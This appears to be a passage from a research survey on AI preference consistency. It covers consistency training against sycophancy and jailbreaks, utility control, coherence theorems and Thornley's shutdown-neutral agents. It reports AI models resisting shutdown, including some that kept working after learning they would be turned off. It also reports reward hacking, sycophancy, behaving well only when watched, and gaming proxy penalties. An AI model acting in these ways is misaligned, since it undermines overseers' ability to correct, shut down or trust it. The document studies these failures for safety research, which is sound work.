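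They tested two versions of this method. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues developed, fine-tunes the model to answer the prompt with the cue as it originally answered the plain prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's internal activations for the prompt with the cue to match those for the plain prompt, over the text that the two prompts share at the end.

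The table shows how often Google's Gemma and Gemini models avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested, on questions from the MMLU exam.

| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

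The Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 percentage points. Gemini had less sycophancy to remove, and its small gain from ACT is within the margin of error. ACT reduced Gemini's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions from 90.3% to 87.8%, and BCT reduced it to 89.1%. Most of the Gemma models kept or slightly improved their accuracy.

Even a model that ignored the user would not score 100%, because it would sometimes choose the suggested answer by mistake. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of the questions wrong without any cue. If those errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it would pick the user's suggestion 13% of the time, so its highest possible score is about 87%. When the researchers copied the activations from the plain prompt into the model as it read the prompt with the cue, it scored 86%. ACT raised the model's score to 64%, about two fifths of the way from its starting score to the 87%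 limit.

Fine-tuning the model on its own answers also preserved its abilities. When the researchers instead used answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%.

The training can change more behavior than developers intend. Irpan and colleagues also used BCT against jailbreaks, treating the jailbreak text as the irrelevant cue. On one test, the share of attacks that worked on Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a test of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers expect that adding such requests to the training data would fix this, but they did not test it.

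Both methods also assume that the model behaves well without the cue. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that if it doesn't, the methods could make it consistently unsafe, and they filtered their data to avoid this.

### What if the model starts out badly?

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested that danger at the UK AI Security Institute. They fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. In the other five, the models wrote answers, and in most cases selected, revised or scored them, then were trained on the results. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often each fault appeared, and the share of training runs that reduced it.

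| Fault | Change after BCT | Change after ACT | Runs that reduced it, across methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 | 72% |
| Relying on a misleading feature of the data | −13.2 | +9.5 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that the difference depends on how stable a fault is. Their models cheated in many different ways, whereas the sycophantic answers followed one pattern of praise and agreement. Training for consistency would therefore weaken the cheating and strengthen the sycophancy, much as it pushes a model that answers "yes" 70% of the time to answer "yes" more often.

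These results are compatible with those of Irpan and colleagues, whose models usually answered the plain questions honestly. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so their own answers often showed the behavior that the training was meant to remove.

The sycophancy result may not apply to most deployed models. Consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in base Llama 3.1 models, but hardly changed it (−0.2 points) in the instruction-tuned versions. The test was also narrow, because it measured only whether a model would confirm a user's wrong answer to one kind of arithmetic problem.

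Another comparison suggests that self-training alone does not cause the increase. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points when the researchers trained models on a single self-generated answer, with no selection or revision, but rose by 7.8 points when the models revised their answers first. Developers therefore can't assume that revised answers are safer to train on than first drafts.

### Replacing a model's utilities

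Consistency training uses a model's own answers as the standard. *Utility Engineering* instead trains a model to adopt preferences chosen by the researchers, a method it calls utility control. The target preferences come from a simulated citizen assembly, modelled on real assemblies in which a representative sample of the public discusses a contested issue.

For each of 12,746 questions about which of two outcomes is better, the researchers drew six citizen profiles from US census data. Each profile listed age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state, and the researchers added a political party at random. Llama-3.3-70B role-played each citizen and voted. The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to match the vote shares, so if four of the six citizens chose A, the model should choose A two thirds of the time. A second term in the training loss kept the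 model's internal activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions held out of training. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can substantially change a model's forced choices, but weaker evidence that the new preferences extend to unfamiliar outcomes, because all the questions drew on the same 373 outcomes. Each outcome appeared in an average of about 55 training questions, so the model could answer new pairs by learning how the assembly ranked familiar outcomes.

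The researchers also report less political bias after training, based on a chart that compares the model with simulated politicians. Their design partly determined this result. They gave each citizen an equal chance of being a Democrat or a Republican, regardless of their other characteristics, and included no independents. They told the simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views and the Republicans not to assume moderate ones.

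### What a simulated assembly can establish

A simulated assembly is useful for testing the training method because it supplies thousands of votes cheaply and the researchers know exactly what the model should learn. They can also use it to see how this target changes with the mix of citizens or the instructions the citizens receive.

The votes cannot establish what the American public wants, because they are one language model's guesses about how people with certain characteristics would choose. Any stereotypes in those guesses become part of the target, so a model that agreed more closely with the assembly would imitate the stereotypes more closely. Researchers could check for stereotypes by asking real people with the same characteristics to answer some of the questions.

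The method also cannot establish what a real assembly would decide. Members of a real assembly hear evidence, question experts and try to persuade one another. The simulated citizens only voted, so the method leaves out the deliberation that is supposed to make an assembly's conclusions better considered than the results of an opinion poll.

Six votes are also a noisy measure of even the simulated public's preferences. If 60% of that public preferred A, a random panel of six would favour B 18% of the time and tie 28% of the time. Because each question had its own panel, the majority choices could contradict one another even if every citizen had a consistent ranking. Larger panels would reduce the noise but could still produce Condorcet cycles. Utility control therefore copies any inconsistency in its target unless the developers remove it first.

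### When coherence becomes the target

A model can have bad preferences and still avoid all three of Andrews's penalties. In the shopping example, a chooser that spent its whole budget on the first good, whatever the prices, would have a penalty of zero, even if the first good were sweets and the second were medicine it needed. Andrews accepts this and intends the penalties to supplement other training signals.

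Training on a penalty also turns it into a proxy reward, so the model may learn to do well only on that measure. For example, it could learn to recognise budget problems and always spend the same amount on each good. This rule satisfies Afriat's condition because it maximises a simple utility function. On forecasting questions, the model could assign equal probability to every basic possibility, which would rule out a Dutch book. It would pass both tests without becoming any more consistent when advising users on savings or the weather.

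Andrews suggests having a second model search for problems that expose contradictions, and including several wordings of each problem so that giving them different answers counts as a violation. Both would make simple tricks harder to sustain, but the tests would still cover only the kinds of problem the developer thought to generate. If a language model or a reward model decides whether answers are consistent, the trained model can exploit that judge's errors too. Pres and colleagues warn that people may be especially easy to mislead when they judge consistency from a plausible explanation.

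An improvement in consistency is more convincing if developers didn't train on the test that measures it. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its forecasts also became more consistent with one another. But making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. As an earlier section described, removing contradictions from an AI judge's training data made the judge more consistent but no better at matching human verdicts.

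Training a model to give different answers about its preferences may not change its behaviour either. Pres and colleagues point to evidence that models don't reliably show the traits they report in questionnaires when they are given later tasks. They propose training models so that their self-descriptions match their behaviour, but a model could meet that objective by accurately describing its bad behaviour. Developers who want to improve the behaviour would have to hold the description fixed and train the behaviour to fit it.

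Utility control provides a small test of whether new preferences carry over to open-ended answers. After training, Llama-3.1-8B named its highest-utility option on 30.0% of open-ended questions, measured against its new utilities, down from 36.6% before. The researchers interpret this to mean that training mostly preserved the link between the model's utilities and its answers, but that link was already weak. A drop would also be expected if training changed the model's forced choices more than its open-ended answers.

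Neither format required the model to act on its choice, and, as the previous section described, a model's stated preferences can fail to affect its effort. Researchers could test whether utility control changes behaviour by comparing which tasks the model chooses to carry out, or which charities it recommends, before and after training.

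## Is consistency something to want in an AI system?

The usual argument for consistency is that an agent whose preferences form a cycle can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose a booking assistant prefers flight A to flight B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any ticket for one it prefers. Starting with a ticket for A, it pays $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. It now holds its original ticket, has spent $3, and would make the same swaps again. Philosophers call this a money pump. An assistant with any fixed ranking of the three flights would stop after at most two swaps.

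This money pump works only if someone makes the offers and the assistant takes them one at a time without looking ahead. If the assistant foresees all three offers, and refusing one ends the trading, it will stop at C, because it would rather have C for $1 than end up with A for $3. Money pumps that work on agents who plan ahead have to be more complicated.

### Coherence as a ground of trust

Another argument for consistency concerns trust. Ajayi and colleagues, who designed the ladder test, hold that people can trust an agent only if its values are both reasonable and coherent. Reasonable values fall within the range a pluralistic society can accept. If an agent's values are coherent, someone who has seen it choose in one situation can predict what it will do in another. Developers depend on such predictions because they can test a model in only a tiny share of the situations it will meet.

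However, an agent can satisfy every axiom and still be hard to predict from tests. A model that behaves well only when it believes someone is watching may have consistent preferences that depend heavily on being watched, so its test results would be a poor guide to its unwatched behaviour. Conversely, a sycophantic model contradicts itself from one user to the next, but anyone who knows a user's opinion can predict its answer. People can trust a system only if its choices depend on features they can identify and would accept as reasons, which is a different requirement from fitting a utility function.

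### Do theorems force agents to maximise utility?

Some writers on AI risk draw a stronger conclusion from money pumps. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. They argue that advanced AI systems would avoid such strategies and would therefore maximise expected utility, which might lead them to seek power and resist shutdown.

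In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that none of the cited theorems shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem identifies which preferences a utility function can represent, but does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem shows that undominated policies maximise expected utility under some set of probabilities, but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

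A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* offered a simple theorem as a counterexample. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch between possible worlds, and never loses money overall on a series of switches that ends where it began. If it would pay $3 to move from world 1 to world 2, and $2 to move from 2 to 3, it must demand at least $5 to move from 3 back to 1. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it only rules out cycles and does not show that the agent maximises expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. The two eventually agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error. Another commenter thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of constructing the argument.

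### Preferences with gaps

The case against completeness starts from indecision. Suppose someone can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. If they valued the two equally, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. Many people would still be torn, so they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists when either option is slightly improved. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and Caspar Hare discusses choices of this kind in "Take the Sugar" (2010).

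Gaps also seem to expose an agent to a money pump. An agent with the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, since it doesn't prefer what it has. It might then swap the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, losing a dollar overall. If it decided each swap by flipping a coin, it would lose the dollar a quarter of the time.

Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option that the agent considers worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent would keep the album. It doesn't prefer the egg alone to the album, so keeping the album doesn't go against its preferences. Thornley proves more generally that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what offers are coming, and it can work out how it would respond to them.

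The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, considers it irrational for a preference to depend on past choices in this way. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, answers that developers need to know only whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and it plainly can. This answer is convincing for an agent that remembers its earlier choices. But a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations could still lose the dollar if the two offers came in separate ones.

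### Would an inconsistent agent want to change?

An agent that loses money may still have no reason of its own to reform. The booking assistant regarded every swap as an improvement worth a dollar, so by its own standards it made three good trades. Katja Grace takes the opposite side in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay listed on the Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page.

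It is hard to find anything inside the agent that would push it toward coherence. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, and values a loaf of bread at $2. A loaf is then worth both one apple and two apples. By chaining trades like these, the agent could justify moving between almost any two sets of possessions. Its preferences would give it as much reason to become less coherent as to become more coherent.

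Outside pressure toward consistency is easier to explain. If a company's purchasing agent kept paying for series of trades that left it with what it started with, the company would retrain or replace it, whether or not the agent rated those trades as bad. But this pressure removes only the inconsistencies that someone notices and finds expensive. It would do little about an agent that gave conflicting answers to moral dilemmas if those answers never cost anyone money.

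Some alignment researchers doubt that training produces a single ranking. According to shard theory, reinforcement strengthens ways of deciding in the kinds of situation where they earned reward. A model might learn to value accuracy when it reviews code and reassurance when it talks to someone in distress. No fixed set of weights on its values would then describe the model in every context. Such a model might also resist becoming a pure utility maximiser, because it would have to give up much of what it currently values.

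One reply is that the parts of an agent that work together get more done, so they may gradually win out over parts that work against one another. Another is that context can be part of the outcome. Someone who prefers coffee in the morning and tea in the evening is consistent if the options include the time of day. But if any difference in context can count, no behaviour is inconsistent. Even the models that gave misaligned answers only when asked to reply in Python form would count as consistent. Judging whether values are consistent across contexts therefore requires deciding which differences should matter, which the axioms do not specify.

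### How forced choices hide gaps

The ladder test assumes that a model that prefers A to B will still prefer A to B after A improves. This is right even for an agent with incomplete preferences, if the first preference is real. But the test used forced choices. Suppose a model neither prefers one of the egg and the album nor values them equally. Forced to choose, it picks the egg over the album, but it picks the album over the egg with a dollar. It also prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. The three answers form a cycle, although the model's only actual preference is for the extra dollar.

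Gaps can also explain violations of strong stochastic transitivity. If the model chooses at random between options it cannot rank, it picks the egg with a dollar over the egg 100% of the time, but picks either version of the egg over the album only 50% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to pick the egg with a dollar over the album every time.

Thornley (2025) counts an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X, and as lacking a preference if its choice between them is random. By this definition, a model that always picks the album over the improved egg prefers the album, and the cycle is real. But Ajayi and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness that would reveal a lack of preference. Their results are therefore compatible with either a real cycle or a lack of preference.

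A test to separate them would have to vary details that shouldn't matter, such as wording and order, at an ordinary temperature, and then improve one of the options.

| The model's attitude | A against B, across many wordings | Slightly improved A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers B | Nearly always B | Usually still B |
| Values them equally | Varies | Nearly always A |
| Has no verdict | Varies | Still varies |

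The last two rows are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. A model might have a complete ranking but compare the egg with the album very noisily. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and the improvement is worth 1, the model would pick the improved egg about 54% of the time. Distinguishing that reliably from 50% would take more than a thousand answers. Testers could instead increase the improvement step by step and record how large it has to be before the choice becomes firm. They could also offer separate answers for "equally good" and "I can't compare them", though a model may have learned to give such replies out of caution.

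### Gaps on purpose

Thornley wants developers to deliberately create gaps in an agent's preferences to solve the shutdown problem. Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips and can influence when people turn it off. If its preferences are complete, it will be indifferent between early and late shutdown only when the two are exactly equally good. If late shutdown would yield one more paperclip, the agent would have a reason to resist early shutdown.

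The proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole course of action up to shutdown. The paperclip agent would still prefer 100 paperclips to 99 in a long run, but it would have no preference between any long run and any short one, however many paperclips each produced. By contrast, a large enough improvement to the egg or the album would create a preference between them.

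Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the chances of different shutdown times. The following example shows why the agent wouldn't give anything up to avoid shutdown.

| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the off-switch alone | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 |
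| Spend one paperclip to block it | 9 | 99 | 10% | 90 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the averages and blocks the switch. The neutral agent compares the results for each shutdown time and leaves the switch alone, because blocking it means one fewer paperclip in either case. The proposal is attractive because the agent does this even though its goal is absurd. Thornley presents it as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

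In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested the training method on two small language models. They gave the models 2,048 multiple-choice prompts with better and worse options for short and long runs, and reduced the reward when a model kept choosing the same length. The probability Qwen3-8B put on long runs fell from 99.5% before training to 49% afterwards. They then asked new questions in which the model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every run length. With training, the average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B.

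The training therefore partly carried over to a kind of question it had not covered, but Llama also became reluctant to extend a run when doing so would have improved its score at every length. Both tests measured the probabilities of labelled answers, so they don't show what an agent would do with a real off-switch. The researchers also concede that neutrality alone doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown. They expect exact copies to be neutral too, and expect a neutral agent not to sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing.

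*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also connects incomplete preferences with shutdown. It models the problem as a game in which a person sends an AI system a shutdown instruction along with information about their preferences, and the system tries to satisfy those preferences.

### The price of not caring about time

The main objection is that people often want an agent to keep working. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) considers an agent that collects coins and can press a button to extend its run. A short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 100, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. The neutral agent would still press it only half the time if the long run yielded a million coins. With ten possible lengths, it would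 choose the longest only a tenth of the time.

The standard measure of usefulness in these experiments doesn't capture the loss, because it compares an agent only with the best possible result for the run length it chose. The neutral agent scores 100% on this measure. Cullen and colleagues agree that the expected number of coins would better match the ordinary meaning of "useful", but an agent would have to prefer longer runs to score well on it.

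Thorstad also questions whether the sacrifice is necessary. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be harmful, and an agent that cares about human wishes should take it into account. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. In the study Thorstad examines most closely, three leading models kept working through a list of maths problems in 88–95% of trials after learning that the next request would shut them down. But they had been told to finish the task. In follow-up work by Google DeepMind researchers, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models tested.

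These replies depend on the agent understanding and caring about what people want, but Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that don't. The proposal's drawback is also smaller when people decide how long an agent runs, because they can schedule a longer run themselves. It is larger for agents that have to keep themselves running to do their job, such as one that must renew its own server during a long calculation.

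### Consistently wrong or roughly right?

Whether a consistent agent with a wrong objective is better than an inconsistent one with a roughly right objective depends on how much freedom each has. Suppose two assistants each make 100 equally important decisions. One consistently follows a wrong objective that agrees with the user's in 90 of them. The other aims at what the user wants but errs at random in 20. The consistent assistant does better because it makes 90 good decisions and the other makes 80.

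That advantage can disappear if the assistants influence which decisions they face. The consistent assistant will steer towards situations where its objective offers the largest rewards, and these may be the situations where that objective differs from the user's. The other assistant's random errors have no consistent direction. Similarly, the fully optimised policy in the earlier three-response example always gave the most overrated response.

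Random errors are still dangerous when nobody can undo them. An agent with a 1% chance of deleting a user's files at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. An adversary can also exploit random errors. If a model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. Greater consistency would help in both cases, provided the model settled on the right behaviour. For an agent with wide powers and an objective that nobody has been able to check, more consistency could make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

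### Should one ranking cover everything?

A system that serves many people may also have good reason to leave some comparisons open. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews arguments for going beyond the usual assumption that one complete and transitive ranking represents the preferences of a person or an artificial agent. A simple way to leave comparisons open is to accept a range of weights for different values, and to rank one option above another only if it wins under every weighting in that range.

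In the earlier rubric, response A scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for friendliness, and response B scores 7 and 8. Suppose people consider any weighting reasonable as long as accuracy counts at least as much as friendliness and at most twice as much. B wins if the two count equally, and A wins if accuracy counts double. The rule requires all reasonable weightings to agree, so it doesn't rank either response above the other. Raising A's friendliness to 5.5 doesn't change that, just as a dollar didn't settle the choice between the egg and the album. Raising it to 8 does, because A then wins under every weighting. The rule never produces a cycle, because each weighting gives a transitive order and the rule follows only the rankings they all share.

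Defenders of a single ranking can reply that the system still has to give an answer. If it always gives A, it has in effect adopted a weighting without disclosing it, and if it chooses at random, it treats people with the same question differently. A published ranking would at least let people see the trade-off and object to it. The case for leaving the comparison open is strongest when the system can let the user decide. A writing assistant can show the user both versions and ask which they prefer, but a self-driving car about to crash has no time to ask.
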